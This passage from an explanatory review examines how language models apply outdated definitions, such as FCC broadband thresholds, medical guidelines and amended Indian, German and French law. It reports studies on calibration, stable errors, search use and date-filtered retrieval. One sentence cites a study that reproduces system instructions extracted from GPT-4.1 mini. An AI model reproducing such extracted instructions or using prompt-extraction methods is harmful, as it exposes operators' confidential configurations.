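Their results on the full set of questions are more convincing. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, and the models' training cutoffs can't explain a decline that begins so early.

To look for a cause, the researchers searched OLMo 2's published training data. The name of the Cochrane journal occurs 144,493 times, and the titles of older reviews occur more often than those of newer ones. The model therefore had more opportunity to learn from older reviews, but the counts don't link any particular answer to a particular text. OLMo 2 was also one of the two models that did better on the latest conclusions, the opposite of what the title counts would suggest.

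A model that has learned from both old and new guidance might also accept whichever one somebody proposes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 195 pairs of contradictory recommendations on diabetes and infectious diseases. One recommendation in each pair came from current guidelines, and the researchers wrote the other, for instance by altering a blood sugar threshold. They then had a model place all the recommendations in 4,290 patient scenarios.

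GPT-4o accepted 90 per cent of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5 per cent of the altered ones. Its average across the two, 65 per cent, was the best of the seven models. A model that accepted everything would have scored 50. Ministral-8B, the most consistent model, accepted both recommendations in 34 per cent of the pairs where it accepted at least one. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 45 per cent, or 70 per cent when Wu and colleagues added current recommendations to the prompt.

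The test shows that models often accept a plausible but incorrect recommendation, which would make it hard for them to reject an old definition. It can't show that old and new guidelines have mixed in training, because the researchers invented the "outdated" advice, so no model could have learned it from old guidelines.

### When models do better on current guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used real old guidelines and got a seemingly opposite result. They compared successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic, identified 721 differences, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The options were the latest recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

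GPT-5 answered 79.7 per cent of questions correctly when they included the year of the latest guideline. When the researchers changed the year to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation the right answer, its accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent. Across the models, accuracy on older guidelines was 25 to 54 per cent of accuracy on the latest ones.

The year in the question sometimes changed GPT-5's answer, but usually did not. Excluding invalid answers and "I don't know", GPT-5 chose the older recommendation about 17 per cent of the time when asked for the latest guideline and about 38 per cent of the time when asked for the older one.

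Guan and colleagues also tested whether models could date each change. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether an old and a new recommendation each agreed with the guidelines then in force. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 55 pairs, of which GPT-5 got two right and GPT-4.1 got one. Answers for most of the other pairs had no consistent pattern. The test is demanding because each pair needs 54 answers, and one or two stray ones may be enough to spoil the pattern.

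With one set of search tools, GPT-5's accuracy on older guidelines rose from 37.7 to 51.9 per cent. With another set, it rose by about 6 points, but accuracy on the latest guidelines fell by about 3 points.

### Can the amount of text explain both results?

Vladika and colleagues found most models slightly closer to old conclusions, while Guan and colleagues found them much better on the latest guidelines. Models also lean towards newer law in some tests on court cases. These findings are compatible if a model tends to give the version, old or new, that its training data discusses most.

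In the guideline study, "latest" means the last in a series, and the latest guidelines date from 2008 to 2026. One from 2012 may have been cited for more than a decade, while the guideline it replaced was perhaps in force for only a few years. More would then have been written about the newer version. A guideline from 2025 has had little time to be cited, and Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on the latest guidelines fell steadily the more recent they were, without a sharp drop at the cutoff.

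The FCC's benchmarks show how the same model could look biased toward both older and newer definitions. The benchmark was 4/1 for about five years, then 25/3 for nine, and has been 100/20 for the two and a half years since. If 25/3 is the most common figure in the training data and the model always gives the most common figure, its answer would be outdated for questions about the present and too recent for questions about the 4/1 period.

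| Year the question concerns | Correct benchmark | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4/1 | 25/3 | too new |
| 2020 | 25/3 | 25/3 | correct |
| 2026 | 100/20 | 25/3 | too old |

A researcher who asked the model only about 2012 would conclude that it favours newer definitions, and one who asked only about 2026 would conclude that it favours older ones.

None of these studies tested the explanation directly by counting the text about each version of a definition and comparing the counts with a model's answers. The title counts for OLMo 2 come closest, but they group reviews by year rather than comparing old and new versions of the same review. Other causes may contribute. Newer guidelines often state what they replace, which could teach a model to prefer them, and developers may reward up-to-date answers in later stages of training. The amount of text is a good explanation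 for why models do worse on recent versions, but it is still uncertain whether it also affects which version of a definition a model gives. Researchers could test this with open models such as OLMo 2.

### Ten questions on an Indian amendment

Indian contract law looks like a good place to see the effect of older text. When one side breaks a contract, a court may order it to do what it promised instead of paying damages, a remedy called *specific performance*. Indian courts had discretion over this remedy until a 2018 amendment made it the normal outcome, subject to exceptions. By then, they had published many decades of judgments under the old rule.

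*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer services on 60 cases in early 2026. The facts came from established cases, with names and dates removed. Only ten of the 60 cases concerned the amended law. ChatGPT scored 70 per cent on those ten and 92 per cent on the other 50, Perplexity scored 60 and 80 per cent, and Meta AI scored 50 and 72 per cent.

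The researchers suggest that the models applied the old rule because of the volume of older judgments, but say that they can't establish this. Only ten cases tested the amendment, and each service got just one more wrong there than on the ten about damages and contract terms, where nothing comparable had changed. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so its mistakes may come from the pages it found. One mistake was a notice period of seven days, which has never been the law; the amended act requires 30.

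The services also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a 9 or 10 to all 19 of its wrong answers across the 60 cases.

### Asking for an earlier meaning

If a model has learned several meanings of a word, someone might hope to get an earlier one by asking for it. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* with 303 words that were new or had changed in meaning. They told three models to use only knowledge from before a given year, then asked for definitions. A model limited to knowledge from before 2016, for example, should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock, not as a video platform.

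The instruction succeeded for 67 to 69 per cent of the words, depending on the model. The researchers also tried having the model first restate its cutoff, or first recall a relevant fact and its date. The best combination added 4.3 points for GPT-4o and less for the other two models. Recalling a fact without restating the cutoff slightly lowered the success rate for all three. Across all prompts, success ranged from 62 to 72 per cent.

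These figures make the method look more reliable than it is, because success required only a shift towards the older meaning. The researchers used a program to measure how similar each answer was to the old and new definitions, and then calculated

share of old meaning = similarity to old / (similarity to old + similarity to new).

A word counted as a success if the instruction raised this share. Suppose a model's usual answer has a similarity of 0.3 to the old definition and 0.9 to the new one, for a share of 0.25. If the instruction changes these similarities to 0.4 and 0.8, the share rises to 0.33 and the word counts as a success, even though the answer is still much closer to the new definition.

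The same prompts worked better on historical events. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 events had ever occurred, with a cutoff set at or before the year of each event. Restating the cutoff and recalling a fact raised the success rate from 72 to 89.5 per cent. But the model only had to answer "no" about these events, whereas for a changed word it has to produce the earlier meaning.

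The county's table for 2016 to 2022 needs the earlier meaning too. If the instruction only tells the agent to answer as if it were 2022, the agent still has to recall the right benchmark, and these results suggest it may not. Writing "25/3" in the instruction at least removes the need for recall.

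## Why an outdated reading gives the model no warning

Unlike an unfamiliar abbreviation, the word "broadband" gives the county's agent no obvious reason to look it up. The agent can easily sort every address on Mill Lane with the 25/3 benchmark, and a total of three homes is plausible.

People who read in a second language have the same trouble. *The lexical plight in second language reading* (Laufer, 1997) distinguishes "words you don't know" from "words you think you know". *The Counts of Dracula and Monte Cristo* (Parent et al.), a study of words with several meanings in books for learners, cites Laufer's observation that learners who know only one meaning of a word tend to apply it even when the sentence then makes no sense. An outdated benchmark is harder to catch because the sentence still makes sense.

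Language models may have an internal version of this problem, though the evidence comes from names, not technical terms. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. It also found that these patterns affect whether the model answers. Changing them could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

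A model can recognise a name and still be wrong about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish Bielik models, measured how widely a model's internal activity spreads when it reads a name. The measure could pick out an invented athlete, "Roman Lewandowicz", but could not show whether the model was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a title he never won. If technical terms work the same way, "broadband" will look familiar whichever benchmark the model has learned.

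### Questions with the definition left out

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested this by inventing vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some were common words with their usual meaning. The researchers chose each term's type and meaning before they generated any text. A model then wrote four-option questions about passages that used the terms, and other models answered them without seeing the definitions.

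Restaurants normally count one "cover" per guest, but suppose a group counts one per table. Asked how many covers a waiter should record for four guests at one table, a model that doesn't have the group's definition will probably answer four, when the right answer is one.

Two models answered the same 456 questions: DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6-astra, OpenAI's current flagship. The table shows how often each was wrong.

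| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Random guessing would be wrong 75 per cent of the time, so both models inferred a good deal from the passages. The passage is their only guide to a made-up word, but a familiar word also has a usual meaning, and Wu and Xiao think the models rely on it. An agent that looked up only rare words would therefore catch the made-up terms but miss the familiar ones, which cause the most errors.

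GPT-6-astra, the stronger model, improved on DeepSeek least on the redefined words. It made 6 errors on words in their usual meaning, compared with DeepSeek's 21, and 20 on made-up words, compared with 40. On redefined words, it made 57, compared with 69. This is the expected result if the models lack a fact about the restaurant group, because greater general ability can't supply it.

Each kind of term had different questions, so the ones about redefined words may also have been harder for other reasons. But this is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because when the prompt included a short explanation based on the definition, DeepSeek's overall error rate fell from 28.5 to 2.9 per cent and GPT-6-astra's fell from 18.2 to 1.8 per cent.

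### Stable errors

A common way to check a model's answer is to ask again and see whether it changes. This catches random mistakes but not a *stable error*, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Wu and Xiao looked for stable errors in a larger set of 761 questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash first gave its most probable answer to each question, then answered ten more times with random sampling. Sampling should produce each option about as often as the probability the model assigns it. The table shows the results for the questions the model got wrong the first time.

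| Kind of term | First answers wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Wrong after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Made-up word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Common word, usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |
| **All** | **229 of 761** | **93 (41%)** | **142 (62%)** |

A majority vote takes the most frequent of the ten answers. This corrects occasional mistakes, but if the model usually gives the wrong answer, voting makes that answer even more likely. In the earlier example, the model gives 25 Mbps as the broadband threshold 80 per cent of the time and 100 Mbps otherwise. A vote among ten answers would return the outdated 25 Mbps about 97 per cent of the time.

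The 38 per cent of errors that the vote corrected may overstate the benefit of voting. In 61 of those 87 cases, all ten samples were right, so any one of them would have corrected the error without a vote. It is also odd for a model to give one answer as its most probable and then a different one ten times in a row, so the first answers and the samples may have differed in some way besides the random sampling. Excluding those 61 cases, the vote corrected only 26 of 168 errors.

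Stable errors also occur in ordinary question answering, where no definition has changed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model's first answer and 15 samples all mean the same wrong thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeating a question will reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors.

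### Does low confidence give a warning?

An agent could still avoid the problem if it were less sure of its answers when it lacked a definition, because it could then look up only the doubtful terms. To test this, researchers need a measure of how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual one is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As an example, here are five invented answers with the confidence a model stated for each.

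| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | yes |
| B | 90 | no |
| C | 80 | yes |
| D | 70 | yes |
| E | 60 | no |

Pairing each wrong answer (B and E) with each right one (A, C and D) gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in four of them (B with A, and E with all three), so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. It would be around 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness, and 1 if every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one.

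Wu and Xiao calculated this for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 456 questions, using its stated confidence and, separately, how much its ten samples disagreed.

| Kind of term | Stated confidence | Disagreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Made-up word | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 0.64 | 0.60 |

For redefined words, neither stated confidence (95 per cent interval 0.38 to 0.55) nor disagreement (0.49 to 0.62) is clearly better than chance. Both signals are somewhat useful for made-up words, especially stated confidence. If the agent looked up definitions only when it was unsure, it would tend to look up visibly strange terms.

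Checking with a second model did not solve the problem here. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read the same questions without the definitions. Its uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.81 for words in their usual meaning but only 0.54 for redefined words. The larger models also failed on many of the same questions. DeepSeek got 78 per cent of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed wrong, compared with the 29 per cent expected from its overall error rate.

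Tan and colleagues had more success with a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A detector trained on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model did better than one that used the answering model alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

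The results differ partly because Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer by the other model, while Tan and colleagues required the same error every time. The questions also differ, since one model may have learned a science fact that another missed, but no model could have learned the restaurant group's private definition. For "broadband", a second model trained in 2026 might help, but one that also stopped learning in 2023 would probably repeat the 25/3 benchmark.

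Confidence was more informative once a model had the definition. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. On the invented vocabularies, the AUROC of that score was 0.64 without a definition and 0.82 with an explanation drawn from a definition. The explanation also cut Jev's error rate from 41.8 to 4.6 per cent, so the two AUROC figures describe different sets of errors. Still, the result suggests that an agent's high confidence is a better sign of a correct answer after it has looked up a term than before.

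### Definitions written from memory

Asking the agent to define its terms before it starts is a sensible precaution, but if it writes the definitions from memory, it may only restate its old assumption. The county's agent would write "broadband: at least 25/3" and then apply it.

Wu and Xiao compared three kinds of definition on the 761 questions: the source definition, a short explanation a model drafted from the source, and an explanation DeepSeek itself wrote when given only the general field.

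| What DeepSeek V4 Flash had | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 69.9% | – | – |
| Its own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |
| Explanation drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |

The model's own explanations changed many answers, but made them worse almost as often as they made them better. A principal who saw the agent write out careful definitions might trust the result more, but would have very little reason to do so.

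Some of the gain from the source definition could have come from matching words, because the right option often shared words with the definition. The researchers therefore picked out 180 questions on which none of the three texts pointed to an option through shared words. On these, accuracy was 61.7 per cent with no definition, 91.1 per cent with the source definition, and 54.4 per cent with the model's own explanation. So the source supplied something that the model could not, and the model's own explanation made its answers somewhat less accurate.

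*KoAGE* (2026), a test of models on new Korean words, reports that a model can keep its existing analysis of a familiar word even when it has the correct definition. This was rare, at least in the invented vocabularies.

### How far the results apply to outdated terms

These experiments concern definitions specific to one document or organisation, not definitions that changed over time. But in both cases, a familiar word's usual meaning fits the passage and the text contains no sign of another, so a model should also have difficulty noticing that a definition has changed.

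The study's exact error rates probably won't carry over to technical terms that have changed. A model whose training data runs to 2026 has had some chance to learn the 100/20 benchmark, so its definition of broadband might be right, or its samples might disagree with one another. A date in the prompt could also indicate that regulators may have acted since the model's training ended. But years of text in which 25/3 was correct could make a model surer of an old benchmark than of an ordinary meaning that it has to stretch to fit a restaurant. The study didn't measure which effect is larger.

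The questions have weaknesses. Models drafted the answer keys, and when two other models checked 20 of the keys for the invented vocabularies, both supported 18. One of the researchers reviewed four of these questions and rejected one, which did not change the count of 93 stable errors. Each question also forced a choice among four options, so a model could not ask for a definition or search for one. The tests of repeated answers on these vocabularies covered only DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-6-astra made many of the same errors, but its confidence might better indicate when it is wrong.

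*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with change over time. It tested six models with 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. The models' training cutoffs ran from September 2022 to June 2024, so some of the facts had changed after each model's cutoff.

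The researchers tested whether a model's uncertainty could identify the changed facts. One measure was *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words and low when most of it is on one. The average AUROC for each standard method fell between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Outdated answers also tended to repeat across samples, so methods that measure disagreement between samples rated them as reliable.

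In a study by Elbadry and colleagues, models' outdated answers were less certain on average than their correct ones, but not by enough to be useful as a warning. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for answers naming someone who had never held the post. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55 per cent of the outdated answers, and 31 per cent of them had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. The researchers conclude that methods based on uncertainty cannot, by construction, detect outdated knowledge, but that is stronger than their numbers support. They were separating changed facts from unchanged ones, and the models also got most of the unchanged ones wrong, so uncertainty was high in both groups.

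These figures cover answers that named someone who had already left the post by the model's cutoff. The 25/3 benchmark is more like the case of an official who was still in office at the cutoff and left later. A model might well be more confident in naming that official, since its most recent training data supported the answer.

### Signals that do detect change

In the same study, a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, worked much better. Elbadry and colleagues trained the probe on examples they had labelled as changed or unchanged. On facts outside its training examples, it identified changes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model.

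A model can't have learned about events after its training, so the probe must use something else. Further experiments suggest that it responds to competition between several possible names for the same post, which might be a sign that the post often gets a new holder. In another test, the researchers gave the same questions to pairs of models, one trained before a change and one after it, and the earlier model nearly always had the higher probe score. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff, which could account for some of the difference.

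The models seem to make little use of this signal. When the researchers removed a related pattern from Llama 2's internal activity, none of 300 answers changed. An operator who wanted a warning would need access to the model's internal activity and a set of labelled changes to train on. The six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers tested posts and owners, not the meanings of words.

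It may be easier to recognise that an answer could change than to detect that it has. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that the confidence and internal representations of six models differed between facts that change and facts that don't. Training can strengthen this difference. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) trained models on text with dates attached, then asked them about future years. These models were more uncertain about later years, and most uncertain about facts that change often, while a model without this training had the same low uncertainty throughout.

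Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, compared this kind of uncertainty with asking a model directly whether an answer will change. They collected 4,757 questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists mark whether each answer would stay the same. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with these labels (0.17 to 0.35). Asking the models directly worked better. Llama 3.1 70B had a weighted F1 score of 0.875, compared with 0.637 for random guessing and 0.906 for a small classifier trained for the task.

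Asking a model directly about a term has had mixed results. When Wu and Xiao asked whether a term had a special use in a given set of texts, the model's answers separated redefined words from ordinary ones almost perfectly in the invented vocabularies (AUROC 0.98). In real text, the answers poorly predicted which terms needed a definition. Their correlation with how often a definition corrected the model's errors was 0.17 for the jargon of Reddit communities and −0.24 for a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation.

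The agent would probably recognize that the number of homes on Mill Lane with broadband can change, because providers upgrade their networks. But it could fetch this month's speeds for all four addresses and still classify them by the 2015 benchmark. To catch the error, it would also have to ask whether the definition of broadband can change.

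## Finding the definition in force

A model's low confidence is a weak sign that a familiar term is out of date, so an agent needs other reasons to look one up. It usually has the tools to do so. If the county office asked whether the FCC had changed its broadband benchmark since 2023, an agent with a search tool would very likely find the 2024 report. But the office asks how many homes on Mill Lane have broadband, and nothing in that request mentions a benchmark.

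In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) measured how much this matters. They collected deaths and departures from office that occurred after the stated cutoffs of the eight models they tested, and wrote a direct and an indirect request about each. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, they asked directly whether he was alive. They also asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book, and any answer that recommended Hoare was wrong.

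Six of the models had a search tool from their own developer. With that tool and high reasoning effort, five of the six correctly answered at least 96.5 per cent of the direct questions about deaths. On the indirect requests, accuracy was a median of 27.5 percentage points lower for deaths and 15 percentage points lower for people who had left office. The main cause was that the models did not check. When they all used the same search tool, at least three-quarters of the wrong answers about deaths came without any search that could have revealed the death. This was true for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

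Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. They did not test definitions, which probably resemble the deaths more closely. A definition rarely changes, but when it does, every answer that relies on the old one is wrong.

The wording of a request also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked commercial models 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025. GPT-5 mini searched on 98 per cent of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and on 82 per cent of the others. For Grok 4 Fast, the figures were 99 and 77 per cent. The study is preliminary, with small or older models and one run per question. Still, adding "as of October 2026" to the county's instruction is easy and may well prompt a search.

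Some developers also list topics that call for a web search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions extracted from GPT-4.1 mini, whose listed topics include "policies", "releases" and "arcane regulations". A request to count homes doesn't look like any of these.

### A check before the work starts

The following check draws on the research on outdated terms and the cases of broadband, fatty liver disease and food labels. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

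1. List the terms that decide the result. On Mill Lane, "broadband" decides which addresses count.
2. For each term, ask whether somebody revises it regularly. Regulators revise thresholds, medical societies revise diagnostic criteria, legislatures amend statutes and developers change software interfaces.
3. Look for an edition, version number or date in the task. Any of these suggests that several versions exist and that the latest may be the wrong one. If the task has no date, ask for one or state which date the work assumes.
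4. Try the learned sense on the documents. If the county's file marks 2 Mill Lane, with its 50/10 connection, as lacking broadband, whoever compiled the file was not using 25/3.
5. Compare the time since the model's cutoff with how often the term changes. This requires today's date, which the operator should put in the prompt.
6. If any of steps 2 to 5 gives a reason for doubt, retrieve the source definition and the dates on which it took effect and ended. Search separately for amendments and postponements, and check whether the rule that uses the term has changed. Write the definition and its date next to the result.

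The signs in steps 2 to 5 are reasons to look up a term, but none of them shows that the learned sense is wrong. Pletenev and colleagues tested the sign in step 2 with their classifier, which estimates whether an answer will stay the same. On its own, that estimate did not distinguish Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 on six sets of questions, and chance is 0.5.

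Checking every assumption would be slow, because most of them never appear in the answer. Phukan and colleagues recommend weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it. A rough calculation can help with the likelihood. If a term changes on average once every *T* years, at random times, the chance of at least one change in the *t* years since the cutoff is

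1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

The FCC raised its benchmark in 2010 and 2015, so training data that ended in December 2023 could include two changes in 14 years, or one every seven. At that rate, the chance of another change by October 2026, 2.8 years later, is about 33 per cent. This is only a guide, because real changes don't come at random times, but a one-in-three chance of reporting the wrong total justifies a search.

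### An emailed objection under German law

A search can also return the wrong version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) studied this with 312 questions about German statutes.

In one of them, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another home, so objects by email on 20 February on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a letter signed by hand. Is the landlord right?

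Two months earlier, the landlord would have been right that the tenant's emailed objection was invalid. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required the objection to be in writing, which in German law means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", a readable declaration that names the sender and is on a durable medium. An email meets that requirement, so the tenant's objection is valid. A model that learned only the old rule would wrongly call it invalid.

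The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 697 questions from changes in six statutes, covering civil, criminal procedure, tax, building and commercial law. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the questions and accepted 312. They often rejected a question because the amendment had changed only the wording, or because both versions of the law led to the same result.

Of the accepted questions, 115 depended on amendments made after the models' cutoffs, like the tenancy case. The other 197 required an older version of the law. In 84 of these, the model also had to combine several provisions. In one, an auditor's careless work in March 2020 cost a company 1.2 million euros. The law then capped the auditor's liability at 1 million, so the company can't recover the full amount, although it could under the present cap of 1.5 million.

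Each model answered in four settings:

- from memory, without any documents;
- with web search;
- with statutes filtered by date, from which the system retrieved the passages most similar to the question;
- with statutes filtered by date, from which the model chose provisions using the table of contents.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the law it applied. A legal expert independently graded 192 of the answers, and the two sets of grades agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85.

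ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the 115 questions about later amendments. The table shows the percentage of answers with full marks.

| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Date filter, similar passages | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |
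| Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |

When answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome far more often than it fully identified the right version. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so a model could be right by luck. None of ChatGPT-5.1's answers from memory got full marks for reasoning, and even with the date filter, only about half of each model's answers did.

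Web search hardly helped ChatGPT-5.1 but greatly helped Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model used its own developer's search tool and chose whether to search, so the difference could come from how often the models searched, what they searched for or what the tools returned. Giving an agent web search is therefore little assurance that it will find an amendment.

The results from memory are harder to interpret because the prompt required the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. With no texts provided, a model that followed this literally would have refused all 115 questions, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. Newer models have also replaced both, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the settings than for estimating what current models can do.

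### When the older version is right

Three newer models answered the 197 questions that required older law. The table again gives the percentage of answers that received full marks for the version of the law they applied.

| Model | Provisions needed | Memory | Web search | Date filter, similar passages | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | one | 35% | 45% | 56% | 48% |
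| ChatGPT-5.2 | several | 18% | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | one | 15% | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | several | 10% | 58% | 52% | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | one | 12% | 15% | 48% | 47% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | several | 10% | 11% | 30% | 32% |

Prior and colleagues write that both methods with a date filter beat every alternative on every measure. However, on questions with several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 earned full marks more often with web search than with the filtered method that supplies the most similar passages. The filter's advantage was smaller for this model than for the two in the tenancy test. ChatGPT-5.2 lost some marks because 11 to 20 of its answers were refusals in each cell of the table where it had filtered statutes.

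DeepSeek's web results are not directly comparable because it had no search tool of its own. A script ran a Google search and placed excerpts in the model's prompt.

With web search, outcome scores were about 0.20 to 0.24 lower for cases before October 2014 than for later ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Web search probably did worse on older cases because most web pages about a statute describe its current text.

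### Why filtering by date works

The Munich system stores every version of a provision with the dates on which it was in force. It uses a text pattern to find the date in the question, then discards every version not in force on that date before searching. For the tenant's email, this leaves one version of section 574b.

| Version of section 574b | In force | Form required | Kept for 20 February 2025? |
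|---|---|---|---|
| Old | until 31 December 2024 | handwritten signature | no |
| New | from 1 January 2025 | readable text, such as an email | yes |

Without the filter, the system would have to choose by similarity. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This works well for finding the right subject, but two versions of section 574b that differ in a few words are both about tenants' objections and have almost the same embedding.

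Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they tested some of the questions without the filter, but they give no figure. Their comparison with web search can't isolate the filter's effect, because the filtered system also searched only statutes, whereas a web search may return news articles or commentary.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) isolates the effect of the version better. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre asked eleven models 209 questions about figures in French tax law on particular dates. Article 219 of the tax code, for example, set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓ per cent in 2018, then at 31, 28 and 26.5 per cent in the next three years, and has set it at 25 per cent since 2022.

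When the models received the correct article in its current version, they answered 2.7 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 99.1 per cent when they received the version for the date in the question. With a search system that also had to find the article, the average was 98.3 per cent. Newer models also scored low with current texts, with GPT-5.5 at 8.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 3.3 per cent.

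Readers can infer little from the 2.7 per cent about how often lawyers would get wrong answers, because Cymbler and colleagues chose questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, and for 208 of the 209 the current text did not contain the answer. The 98.3 per cent is more informative, though most of the questions included the article number, which made the search easier. The German scores were lower, probably because those questions required a legal argument about a set of facts, while the French ones required a single figure from the text.

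### What the filter needs

A date filter needs a complete version history. France has an official one, from which Cymbler and colleagues collected 32,436 versions of tax provisions, including 94 of one article on exempt income. Germany has no official history that a program can read, so the Munich team used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial versions. Someone would have to compile the history of the FCC's benchmark from the Commission's reports.

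*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system. When the system adds a document, a model extracts the issuer, the effective date and the earlier documents that the new one replaces, and people review the result. The system answers a question only if it has documents that fit the question's date and scope.

The history must also show when each definition was in force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the date an official system recorded a rule from the date the rule is in force. For the FDA's "healthy" rule, a filter that used the publication date would switch to the new criteria four months early. A web page's publication date is even less reliable because, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes, people often update a page without changing its original date.

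Finally, the question must contain a date, and the system has to choose the right one. The Munich questions contained dates by design, but the county's request has none. The tenancy case has two, one for the notice and one for the objection. Suppose the notice had arrived on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had sent the email on 5 January 2025. A pattern that matched the first date would retrieve the old rule, but the model answer in the study uses the date of the objection.

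Even when a system has a complete history and the right date, the version in force may not be enough to decide a case. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from South Korea, which introduced new size limits for small and medium enterprises in 2015. An addendum to the amendment let firms that exceeded the new limits but had qualified under the old ones keep their status until 31 March 2018. A system that looked up only the main text in force in March 2017 would find the new limits and wrongly exclude such a firm. When Bae added this exception to a program that applied the rules, the program's agreement with companies' own disclosures rose from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.

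Taking the latest document before a given date can also fail. The US tax authority publishes each tax year's amounts the autumn before, so in December the newest document covers the following year. Choosing the applicable version requires rules beyond a date filter.

### When the record shows no amendment

Suppose a register of FCC benchmarks includes the 2015 report but omits the one from 2024. A program that looks up the 25/3 benchmark finds no replacement and reports that 25/3 is in force. It would get the same result if 25/3 were still current, so the lookup alone can't establish whether the benchmark is in force or its replacement was never entered.

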